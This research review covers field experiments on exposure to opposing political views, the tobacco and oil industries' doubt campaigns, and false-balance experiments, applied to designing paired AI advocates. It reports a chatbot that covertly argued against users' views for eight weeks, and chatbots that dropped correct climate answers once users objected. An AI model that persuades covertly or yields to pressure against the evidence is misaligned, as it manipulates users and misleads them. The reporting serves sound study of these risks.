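An unpaid offer of mainstream news is a weak test for backfire, so another group of researchers tried to make backfire especially likely. They gave liberals an incentive to read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives an incentive to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. The 639 people with this task were asked to read an article every other day for twelve days, submit its web address and write a short reaction. Another 319 people had no such task. Browsing records confirmed that, on average, readers visited the sites about as often as expected.

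Readers' positions on the economy, climate change, gun control, immigration and Donald Trump's presidency did not become more extreme. Nor did readers come to dislike the other party more, even those with strong political loyalties. On some issues, they became slightly more hostile toward people who disagreed with them, but these effects disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers also found no effect on trust in institutions, support for compromise or well-being. But six articles are little exposure compared with the roughly 700 messages that Bail's bots retweeted.

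In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much more exposure by paying regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less, and on several questions they moved toward CNN's account rather than away from it. Most of these changes faded after the payments stopped and the viewers returned to their old habits. Because CNN partly replaced Fox in their viewing, the experiment does not show what would happen if people heard more from both sides.

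### Seeing less from one's own side

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what people saw from their own side instead of asking them to read the other. Working with researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, they studied 23,377 users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. For about half, Facebook moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics further down the feed. (Meta had no power to block the results.)

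Like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what people saw. Opposing sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. This works out to roughly 16 more posts a day from opposing sources. Only about 7 percent of what a typical Facebook user saw was political, so perhaps one of those 16 posts was about politics.

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also found no effects among 272 subgroup estimates after correcting for the number of tests. It is reassuring that views did not harden, but so few additional political posts could hardly have done much good or harm.

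People also partly made up for the change. They were more likely than the comparison group to click on, like or comment on each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to do so with each opposing post. Users given two AI advocates might similarly spend their time with the one they agree with, even if both have equal room on the screen.

### A chatbot that quietly disagrees

The most recent of these experiments used AI chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

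Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Neither approach backfired on average.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) similarly distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it. In its survey experiment, people assigned to a chatbot had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, which made the message hard to avoid. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also argues that AI's success at changing minds in studies has not carried over to daily life.

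The quiet chatbot may have had a small effect because people rarely discussed the policy with it and so heard few arguments, or because they heard plenty and ignored them. If they rarely discussed it, the same chatbot could have a larger effect on people who often ask about politics. The comparison may also favor the open conversation because it came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to wear off.

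Paired AI advocates are more like the open conversation, since users know that each AI is arguing for a side. An opposing advocate might have to offset a shift of around 21 points if a user asks one AI to make the case for a policy, but only one point if an ordinary assistant leans slightly to one side over several weeks. A second advocate seems most useful when someone has asked for an argument, and adding one to every conversation would probably achieve little. This assumes that the results for one economic policy apply to other subjects.

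### Why the Twitter experiment had a different result

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why only Bail's found hardening.

| What people saw | How they came to see it | Amount | Change in opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing political accounts on Twitter | Paid, without knowing the content in advance | 24 messages a day for a month | Republicans moved 0.11 standard deviations away; no clear change among Democrats |
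| Opposing news outlets on Facebook | Unpaid offer they could ignore | Whatever the algorithm showed over two months | None found |
| Extreme opposing websites | Incentive to read | About six articles in twelve days | None found |
| CNN, for Fox News viewers | Paid by the hour | Up to seven hours a week for a month | Toward CNN on several questions |
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | Researchers changed the feed | About 16 more opposing posts a day for three months | None found |
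| A chatbot that quietly disagreed | Came up in ordinary use | Occasional arguments over eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot |

The source of the messages may plausibly explain why Bail's result differed from Levy's. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the two and notes that Levy used news outlets. Politicians and commentators may be more openly hostile to the other party than a newspaper is, and hostility does affect how people feel. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a language model reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes shifted their feelings toward the other party by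 two points on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers found no difference between the parties, so hostility alone would not explain why only Republicans hardened in Bail's experiment. It also cannot easily explain why articles on extreme websites had no such effect.

Seeing a lot of opposing material does not necessarily cause backfire. Fox viewers could watch up to about 30 hours of CNN in a month, far more time than it takes to read 700 tweets, and they moved toward what they heard. Hostile sources could still cause backfire when people see them every day, since the people who read extreme websites did so only about six times.

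Whether people chose the exposure could also matter. Levy's participants could turn down the offer, and those who most disliked the other side may have done so. Bail's participants agreed to follow a bot without knowing that it would promote views they opposed, and some may have resented finding out. But payment by itself did not harden the Fox viewers' views, and incentives did not harden the views of the people who read extreme websites.

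Different survey questions explain at most part of the contrast. Bail measured policy opinions, while Levy's clearest result concerned feelings toward the parties. But Levy also measured political opinions, in a sample about fourteen times the size of Bail's, and found no movement in either direction. None of these results shows whether people became less sure of opinions they kept, so weeks of opposing messages could still have caused some unwarranted doubt. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which found no change in belief in false claims.

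Bail's result could also be a fluke, though that is unlikely. If the liberal bot had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one among Republicans in about one experiment in 125. None of the later experiments repeated Bail's design, so they do not establish whether the hardening was real. A better test would randomly vary both the source and the number of messages, for example by giving some Republicans liberal politicians' tweets and others the same arguments in neutral language.

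Until someone runs such a test, developers have some reason to avoid building AI advocates from partisan posts and speeches. An AI can make a party's best argument without the party's insults and, unlike a retweet, can respond to what the user believes.

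## The record of tobacco and climate doubt campaigns

The field experiments on opposing views lasted about three months at most, but American cigarette companies argued against the evidence on smoking for half a century. Oil companies later did much the same with climate change. Both industries were producing *manufactured doubt*, unwarranted doubt that an interested party sets out to create. Lawsuits and leaks have made many of their plans public, so historians know in unusual detail what the companies were trying to do. It is much less clear how far they changed what people believed.

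### Cigarettes as an open question

In December 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette manufacturer met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, they agreed that press coverage of the scientific evidence had put them in a crisis, and they turned to public relations. Three weeks later, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans.

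The full text, in UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Jan. 4, 1954*, attributes four points to "distinguished authorities": that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was no proof smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life. The companies also said they believed their products were not injurious, but they could make all four points without showing this. They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity."

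British tobacco manufacturers took the same position in 1956. They said the evidence on smoking and lung cancer was conflicting and very incomplete, according to a chronology in the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

### How to keep a question open

The campaigns began by demanding certainty. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that the US Surgeon General released a report in January 1964 in which a ten-member committee concluded, after 14 months of study, that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That year, the industry's lobbying group considered an advertisement listing 25 major questions that its opponents had not answered, according to an old article in the Center's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025). Such a list can mislead without containing anything false. Scientists can be sure that smoking causes cancer without knowing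 which chemicals in smoke are responsible, but a reader who sees 25 open questions may assume that the main one is open too.

The companies also paid for real science on other subjects. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a program at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds that gave $45 million to medical researchers between 1979 and 1985. Much of the work was good, and one recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions. But scientific merit was not always the main concern. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, analyzed leaked documents and found that industry lawyers helped choose which projects to fund.

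*Industrial Distraction* (2024) explains how accurate research can mislead people, using Coca-Cola's funding of exercise studies as an example. Exercise does affect health, so the studies can be sound and the scientists independent. Yet the more people hear about inactivity as a cause of disease, the less they may blame sugary drinks. A company that funds research on a different cause can publish every result, whereas the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model of selective sharing has to hold back unfavorable ones.

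The campaigns then needed someone with scientific credentials to speak for the other side. In 1954, the tobacco committee mailed doctors a booklet quoting 36 scientists who questioned the case against smoking. Frederick Seitz, who directed the R.J. Reynolds program, was a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, but he was not an expert on cancer or climate. He later helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which went on to dispute the evidence on global warming.

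Finally, the tobacco industry pressed editors and broadcasters for balanced coverage of both sides, according to Oreskes and Conway. In 1998, a group that included staff from the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon and Chevron drafted a plan to seek the same for climate science. Its criteria for victory included media coverage that reflected "balance" and ordinary citizens recognizing uncertainties in the science. The group wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate, and to spend $5 million on a center that would supply journalists and politicians with information. *The New York Times* reported on the plan that April. It is unclear how much of the plan the group carried out.

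The tobacco companies could create doubt without winning the argument. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces part of a 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, whose author proposed putting arguments about health into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. The author also admitted that the company could not claim cigarettes were good for people, since it had no information to support that. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called the industry's approach a "holding strategy" that was not designed to win.

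The political consultant Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice on climate change in a 2002 memo. He wrote that the scientific debate was closing but not yet closed. Voters thought scientists disagreed, and he expected their views on global warming to change if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore told Republicans to keep scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate. In 2019, he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

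An AI assigned to the wrong side of a settled question could likewise succeed just by leaving the user thinking that the question is open. Paired advocates have two safeguards that the tobacco campaign lacked. Users know that each AI was assigned its side, whereas the tobacco companies presented their research committee as a disinterested effort to find the truth. The opposing AI can also reply immediately, while newspaper readers saw the Frank Statement with no rebuttal beside it.

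### What the companies knew

The case that the companies manufactured doubt, rather than merely disagreed with most scientists, depends on evidence that they knew the scientists were right. In July 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo on how the coming Surgeon General's report might damage the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as critical evidence that senior executives already knew smoking was dangerous.

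The US government sued the major cigarette companies in 1999 under a law written for organized crime. In United States v. Philip Morris (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler's *Final Opinion* found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She concluded that they had repeatedly denied that smoking was harmful and had paid for a public relations campaign to present the link between smoking and disease as an open question, although they acknowledged the danger in internal documents. But she imposed only minor sanctions because an appeals court had limited what she could order, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. A 2009 appeals ruling upheld most of her findings.

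No court has made findings on this scale about oil companies' statements on climate change, so the best evidence comes from comparing Exxon's research with its public statements. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected the temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent of them accurately predicted later warming, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged about 0.2 °C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government models of the time.

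An earlier paper by Supran and Oreskes, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), covered 187 documents. About 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of the company's paid editorials in *The New York Times* did so, and 81 percent expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of choosing documents selectively. A more specific objection is that Mobil paid for many of the editorials before it merged with Exxon in 1999, while most of the internal research was Exxon's. Supran and Oreskes later analyzed the two companies separately and still found that both had misled the public. Exxon did not keep all of its knowledge secret, because its scientists published much of their work in journals, but newspaper readers were unlikely to see those papers.

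### Whether the campaigns changed beliefs

While the tobacco campaign was running, the share of Americans who thought smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968, according to Gallup polls. The campaign did not stop people from learning the truth, but it may have slowed them down. If belief would otherwise have reached 78 percent in 1963, the companies gained five years in which millions of people smoked without accepting the risk. Polls cannot show whether that happened, because the United States cannot be compared with a similar country that had no campaign.

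Panzer wrote in his 1972 industry memo that the strategy had worked in court, where the companies had not yet lost a liability case, but that their standing with the public had declined and would keep declining. A juror who thinks the science is unsettled may refuse to award damages, and a legislator may wait for more research. So the campaign could be worth the money even if most of the public stopped believing it.

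American television later provided a rough test of adding an opposing voice. In 1967, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give significant time to the case against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell over the next three years. In 1971, Congress's ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect, and stations no longer had to run the antismoking messages. Most of them disappeared, and consumption rose slightly for a few years. This suggests that the antismoking messages helped, although taxes, warning labels and continuing news about smoking also affected sales. But the rule added the side with the better evidence. Adding an advocate to a conversation that already reflects the evidence could have the opposite effect.

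Polls on climate change are even harder to interpret. The share of Americans who told Gallup that most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65 percent in 2008 to 52 percent in 2010, then climbed to 71 percent by 2017. Organized efforts to dispute the science continued throughout, so they alone cannot explain both the fall and the recovery. A recession began shortly before the fall, and in 2009 hackers released climate scientists' emails, which critics cited as evidence of misconduct.

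Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 to see what changed public concern. They found that politicians' statements and votes mattered most, along with the economy, and that giving the public scientific information had little effect. Doubt campaigns could still have influenced the public through politicians, for whom Luntz wrote his memo. If a campaign changed what politicians said, and that changed public opinion, this kind of analysis would attribute the change to the politicians.

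Experiments can test individual messages more cleanly. *Manufacturing doubt*, by Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, reports five randomized trials of "alternative causation" arguments, which blame a product's harms on something else. According to *Industry arguments fuel public uncertainty* (2022), a summary from SPECTRUM, the research group behind the trials, participants read real statements about fossil fuels, tobacco, alcohol or sugary drinks. Some read a statement from the industry or a charity it funded, and others read one from an independent scientific or nongovernmental organization.

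People who read the industry's version were more likely to be unsure about the risk or wrongly certain that there was none. EUCAM's *New study assessing how the industry of harmful products engage in misinformation* (2022) reports that the effect was greater among people who knew less about the subject. This supports the idea that pointing to other causes can mislead people without an outright denial. However, the comparison group read an accurate message instead of no message, so part of the difference may come from the independent statements teaching people something, rather than from the industry's statements making them doubt what they knew. The trials also tested only a single reading of one message, with no reply to it. Experiments on news coverage that gives each side equal time are closer to what the campaigns asked of the press.

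Historians have much better evidence of what the campaigns intended than of what effect they had, partly because lawyers needed to prove intent. Courts ordered companies to hand over memos, which record what executives wanted but seldom what the public came to believe. Under federal fraud law, the government had to prove that tobacco companies schemed to deceive people about something important, but not how many people they deceived. The companies argued that the government had not even shown that their statements mattered to people deciding whether to buy cigarettes. The 1998 climate plan called for surveys before and after the campaign, but those would have lacked a comparison group.

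The companies' interests also changed. *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007) reports a talk that year in which the historian Robert Proctor described how cigarette makers had begun telling courts that everyone always knew smoking was harmful, which would leave smokers with only themselves to blame. After decades of trying to create doubt, the companies now had good reason to say they had never succeeded. This change in their argument is a reason to distrust their account of what the public knew, though Proctor is not neutral either, since he has testified against them as an expert witness.

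### AI and doubt about established science

Someone running a doubt campaign today could use AI for much of the work. The most discussed case is an AI tool for criticizing epidemiology, the study of what causes disease in populations. Its developer, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox Jr., has funding from the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association. In 2025, *The Guardian* described the project as an industry-backed researcher's attempt to use AI to amplify his doubts about the dangers of pollutants.

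Cox (2023), in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*, gives a different purpose, which is to help authors and reviewers avoid claiming more than their data support. The paper shows how the tool works on a study of 68.5 million Medicare enrollees, which found that reducing fine-particle air pollution by 10 micrograms per cubic meter lowered the risk of death by 6 to 7 percent. When Cox asked ChatGPT for an overall view, it called this strong evidence that the pollution increased mortality. The tool then took it through the paper section by section:

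1. A script pastes one section into ChatGPT and asks for a table of its claims, the caveats they need and recommended changes. The prompt for the discussion section warns that it may contain unwarranted claims.
2. The script stores each table and feeds the results into later prompts, so that doubts about the methods carry over to the conclusions.
3. The abstract comes last, with an instruction to assess its claims skeptically in light of everything the earlier prompts found.

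By the end, ChatGPT was recommending that the researchers call their evidence "suggestive" and make a more measured policy recommendation. It was responding to different questions about the same study. The main prompts check for overstated claims but not for overly cautious ones.

Many of the resulting criticisms are standard and worth checking. Air pollution does vary with other things that affect health, and the study estimated people's exposure instead of measuring it. But a reviewer could raise similar points about almost any observational study, including those that first linked smoking to lung cancer. A long list of caveats is therefore little reason to doubt a particular study, but a reader who doesn't know how often the tool produces such lists could easily lose too much confidence in it.

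Cox reports in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"* that a trial of the tool with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few people took part. The trade association nevertheless expanded the work in 2024 and 2025, and a newer version reviews batches of papers on particular chemicals. Cox wants to automate these reviews as far as possible and expects the results to be useful in regulatory decisions. The public documents establish who paid for the tool and how it works, but not that Cox or the association intends to create unwarranted doubt. Nobody has shown that the tool has changed a regulation or the public's beliefs.

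A March 2025 paper denying that humans are responsible for climate change is a clearer case of AI-assisted doubt. It listed xAI's Grok 3 as its lead author. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* traces the paper to a website run by the Norwegian Climate Realists, a group opposed to mainstream climate science. The website accepted the paper 12 days after submission, and one of the human authors promoted it as peer-reviewed. A blog post about the paper drew more than a million views.

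Another of the human authors, the astrophysicist Willie Soon, had received more than $1 million from the fossil fuel industry, according to AFP's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*. The paper relied on disputed work by Soon and by Hermann Harde, whom the journal's website listed as its editor-in-chief. It also omitted the prompts, so readers could not tell how far the human authors had steered Grok toward their conclusion. The tobacco companies had needed eminent scientists to make their case look independent, and the supposed neutrality of a machine served the same purpose here. The page views show that the paper reached many people, but they don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

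Chatbots can also reinforce doubt without an organized campaign. UNESCO and University College London tested 33 language models on climate science and presented the results at the COP31 climate summit, according to Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026). The best models answered 88 to 96 percent of basic factual questions correctly, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). But when users kept disputing correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15 models tested this way. About 80 percent of the reversals came after the first objection. A user who already doubts climate science can therefore often get a chatbot to agree. An AI assigned to defend the science might abandon correct answers less often, but a developer would have to test that.

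AI can also help expose researchers' ties to industry. In *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for these ties in studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. An AI advocate could use a tool like this to tell users who funded the studies its opponent cites.

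## Experiments on false balance and perceived expert agreement

The tobacco and oil industries wanted journalists to present two sides. *False balance* means giving two positions equal room when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one of them. Researchers have counted how often newspapers do this and run experiments on how it affects readers. Many of the experiments measure what people think experts believe, which can differ from what people believe themselves. For example, someone can know that most economists prefer a carbon tax to fuel economy rules and still oppose the tax.

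### How often newspapers did it

The best-known study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 stories that discussed whether humans were contributing to warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. Another 35 percent mentioned both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closest to scientists' views at the time. The rest either presented only the human contribution or emphasized doubts about it. Most coverage stressed the human role in 1988 and 1989, but balance became the norm in 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of skeptics became regular sources.

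Boykoff and Boykoff also classed 78 percent of stories about what to do as balanced, and treated this as a second failure because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the paper found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that it confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is fair, because whether to make emission cuts mandatory depends partly on costs and values, so two-sided coverage of that question isn't necessarily false balance. People often ask a chatbot about the science and the policy together, and a good answer might need to be firm about the science while leaving the policy question open.

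The 2004 figures are also out of date. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 2,662 relevant articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. About 90 percent described the human role in climate change accurately, 6 percent were falsely balanced, and 4 percent denied or minimized it. The comparison with 2004 is rough because the newer sample covers more countries and includes letters and opinion pieces. McAllister and colleagues point out that researchers still often cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem.

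Counting articles cannot show what readers conclude from them. In Shapiro's model of news coverage, telling the voter what experts think would make up for uninformative two-sided reports.

### When people can see the count

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested this solution under nearly ideal conditions. Every participant saw exactly how many experts took each position. Some also read one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had picked the comments. The count already showed that there were experts on both sides, so these participants learned nothing new from the existence of a dissenting comment.

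The first three experiments used film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews critics had given each of ten unnamed films, and estimated each film's overall score on a review website, from 0 to 100. Critics had agreed that five films were good and had been divided or lukewarm about the other five. One group also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative.

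People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film than people who saw only the count. The difference was modest in the first two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations. It grew to 0.59 in the third, where participants could not skip the excerpts because they had to rate each one before estimating the film's score. On average, those who read the excerpts estimated scores 30.5 points higher for good films than for mediocre ones, compared with 35.1 points for those who saw only the count. A debate between two AIs would probably hold people's attention at least as well as a pair of excerpts, which is a reason to expect the larger effect.

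Koehler then tested economic issues, on which participants might have opinions of their own. Each of the 393 people in the analysis saw one statement that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The last column of the table gives the chance, calculated from the panel's votes, that two randomly chosen economists would share an opinion.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two economists share an opinion |
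|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

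Participants rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance in the last column, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would support the statement. On a combined measure, reading the two comments considerably reduced perceived agreement on the first two statements and made little difference on the last two. People who read the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough on the first two statements to guide government policy.

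Even mild dissent affected how much agreement people perceived. The economist who disagreed about taxi prices wrote that higher prices at busy times were "probably a good policy" but that some people would lose. Showing the count after the comments instead of before did not reduce the effect. The comments had the least effect on the most concrete question, which asked for predictions about 20 more economists, and that effect was not statistically significant. This suggests that people could still use the numbers when a question called for a number, but that the comments influenced their general impression.

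Koehler offers four possible explanations. First, people may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone picked it because it was unusual. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard generalized from him to other guards, although they knew the researchers had chosen him for his cruelty. Second, seeing two sides may lead people to see the question as having two answers and drift toward an even split between them. Third, the experience of conflict may make everything about the subject feel uncertain. Fourth, two comments that cancel out may dilute the more useful information in the count.

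Koehler considers dilution less likely, because two typical reviews that did not conflict did not blur people's judgments in the same way. That is weak evidence, since people who read the typical reviews also did not differ significantly from those who read the conflicting ones. An AI tool could remind people that each AI was assigned its side. This could help if people forget how the comments were chosen, but might do little if conflict itself makes them feel uncertain.

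After the third film experiment, people who had read conflicting excerpts for all ten films rated agreement among the critics about one standard deviation lower than people who had seen only the counts. This difference may exaggerate the effect, because participants asked whether "the reviews" disagreed could have taken that to mean the excerpts they had just read. Still, someone who regularly uses paired advocates might come to think that experts rarely agree.

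These experiments show that opposing comments can distort people's perception of expert opinion. They do not show that people's own beliefs changed, and few participants are likely to have felt strongly about unnamed films or taxi fares.

### Vaccines, climate and people's own beliefs

Dixon and Clarke came closer to measuring unwarranted doubt in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). They randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article that presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims for it, only claims against it, or unrelated information. Scientists have thoroughly discredited the link, but people who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

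A statistical analysis suggested that the article reduced people's certainty by making them think experts disagreed. This fits Koehler's results, but it is hard to establish which change came first. Someone who has begun to worry about vaccines may conclude that experts must be worried too.

The pair's other experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), gave 320 undergraduates the same four kinds of article. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and said they were less likely to vaccinate their future children. But few of them would face that decision soon, and their worries might fade by then.

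Not every experiment has found an effect. Koehler describes one by Corbett and Durfee in which adding a disagreeing expert to an article did not reliably change how certain the science seemed, although adding contrary research findings did. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, reading two articles that disagreed made one scientific issue seem more uncertain and another less uncertain.

None of this shows whether false balance polarizes people. To find out, Corner, Whitmarsh and Xenias, in *Uncertainty, scepticism and attitudes towards climate change*, gave 173 psychology students at Cardiff University two opposing newspaper editorials about climate change. Some students read a pair about the science, and others read a pair about its politics and morality. All rated 17 statements before and after reading, which produced a skepticism score from −2 to 2. The researchers then split the students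 into a more skeptical and a less skeptical half.

Each half found the editorial that suited its views more convincing, which clearly showed biased assimilation. Both halves became slightly more skeptical, but they did not move apart. The overall average rose from −0.24 to −0.16, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The clearest changes were in students' views on the reliability of the evidence and on disagreement among experts. It made no difference which pair of editorials they had read.

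The students' descriptions of their own reactions differed from their scores. The less skeptical half reported becoming a little more convinced about climate change, although their scores had moved the other way. The more skeptical half reported becoming less convinced. Anyone relying on these reports would have found polarization, as Lord and colleagues did in the death penalty experiment, and missed the small rise in doubt in both halves. A company that asked users how a debate had affected them could make the same mistake.

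This pattern is consistent with unwarranted doubt, but every student read two editorials, so there was no comparison group and the experiment can't establish that the editorials caused it. Regression to the mean would not change the average of the whole sample, but it could have hidden some polarization. The two halves started 1.04 points apart. If first and second answers correlate at 0.9, that gap would shrink by about 0.1 points without any editorials, which would cancel out a real divergence of the same size.

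In *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) reported three experiments on views that contradict the climate consensus. Reading such a view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a statement of the consensus view accompanied it. This happened whether or not the person expressing the view was an expert, which suggests that weak credentials would not stop an AI advocate from creating doubt.

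In an interview for Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp described three ways people may react when opposing sides appear equal. They may doubt that there is a consensus, become confused about what is true, or choose the more comforting option. Someone in the last group could become quite sure that there is nothing to worry about, so an increase in confidence does not always mean the exchange went well.

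### Telling people where the evidence stands

The usual remedy is a *weight-of-evidence statement*, a note beside opposing views about which one most experts or most of the evidence supports. It lets journalists report a minority view without implying that experts are evenly divided. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, people who read such a statement after the contrarian arguments showed no drop in perceived consensus or in their own belief in climate change, and in some cases both rose. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) concluded more cautiously that such statements can remove some of the uncertainty people perceive when they read conflicting claims.

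Koehler's finding that an exact count did not protect participants is compatible with this, because everyone in his experiments saw the count. He measured how opposing comments affect people who have the count, but did not test how much worse off they would have been without it. A statement could undo most of the damage and still leave people with a less clear picture of expert opinion than if they had read no comments.

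Wording and presentation probably matter. Koehler cites research in which a numerical statement about vaccines and autism had a larger effect on people's own beliefs when a photograph of scientists accompanied it. He also suspects that a video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than his short written comments did. An AI debate is closer to the video, so a line of small print beneath it may not be enough to correct the distortion.

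People who distrust scientists might resent being told what scientists think. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. It found that messages about the climate consensus may provoke some resistance among conservatives, but found no evidence that they backfire. A more ordinary problem is that such messages change people's own beliefs and support for action less reliably than they change what people think scientists believe.

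Another way to convey the weight of evidence is to put more people on the better-supported side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tried this in three experiments with 887 participants, mostly students in Germany (*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 2020). Participants read about a made-up disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which someone attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty. The panel had either three people on each side or five vaccine advocates and one opponent.

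The five-to-one panel did not protect viewers' attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated, even in the third experiment, where all five advocates spoke. Most viewers recalled exactly how many people were on each side, so they had noticed the imbalance. The ratio may have been too small, since one dissenter in six still suggests a substantial minority. All the advocates also worked for the same agency, which may have made them seem like one source. Schmid and colleagues doubt both explanations because other research found that a four-to-one majority was persuasive, even when its members relied on the same original source.

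These results suggest that adding more AIs to the stronger side of a lopsided debate may not fix it, especially since several copies of one model would look even less independent than five colleagues.

A short warning worked better. In the second and third experiments, some viewers first read a general explanation of false balance and a warning that they might encounter it. Their confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get it fell less. The warning also protected their general attitude toward vaccination in the second experiment, but this effect was not significant in the third. The benefits were small, and participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

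Viewers also could not learn from the warning whether the discussion they were about to watch was falsely balanced. An AI tool could easily show the same text before every debate, but the text might then make people dismiss the weaker-looking side of open questions. The experiments could not detect this effect because every discussion was about the same recommended vaccine.

### Whether to answer a denier

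Rebutting the denier had a larger effect than warning the audience. In the same three experiments, the advocates either rebutted the attack on the vaccine or stayed silent. The published test statistics imply that, if the groups were about equal in size, a rebuttal prevented roughly half of the damage to attitudes in the first two experiments and three-quarters in the third.

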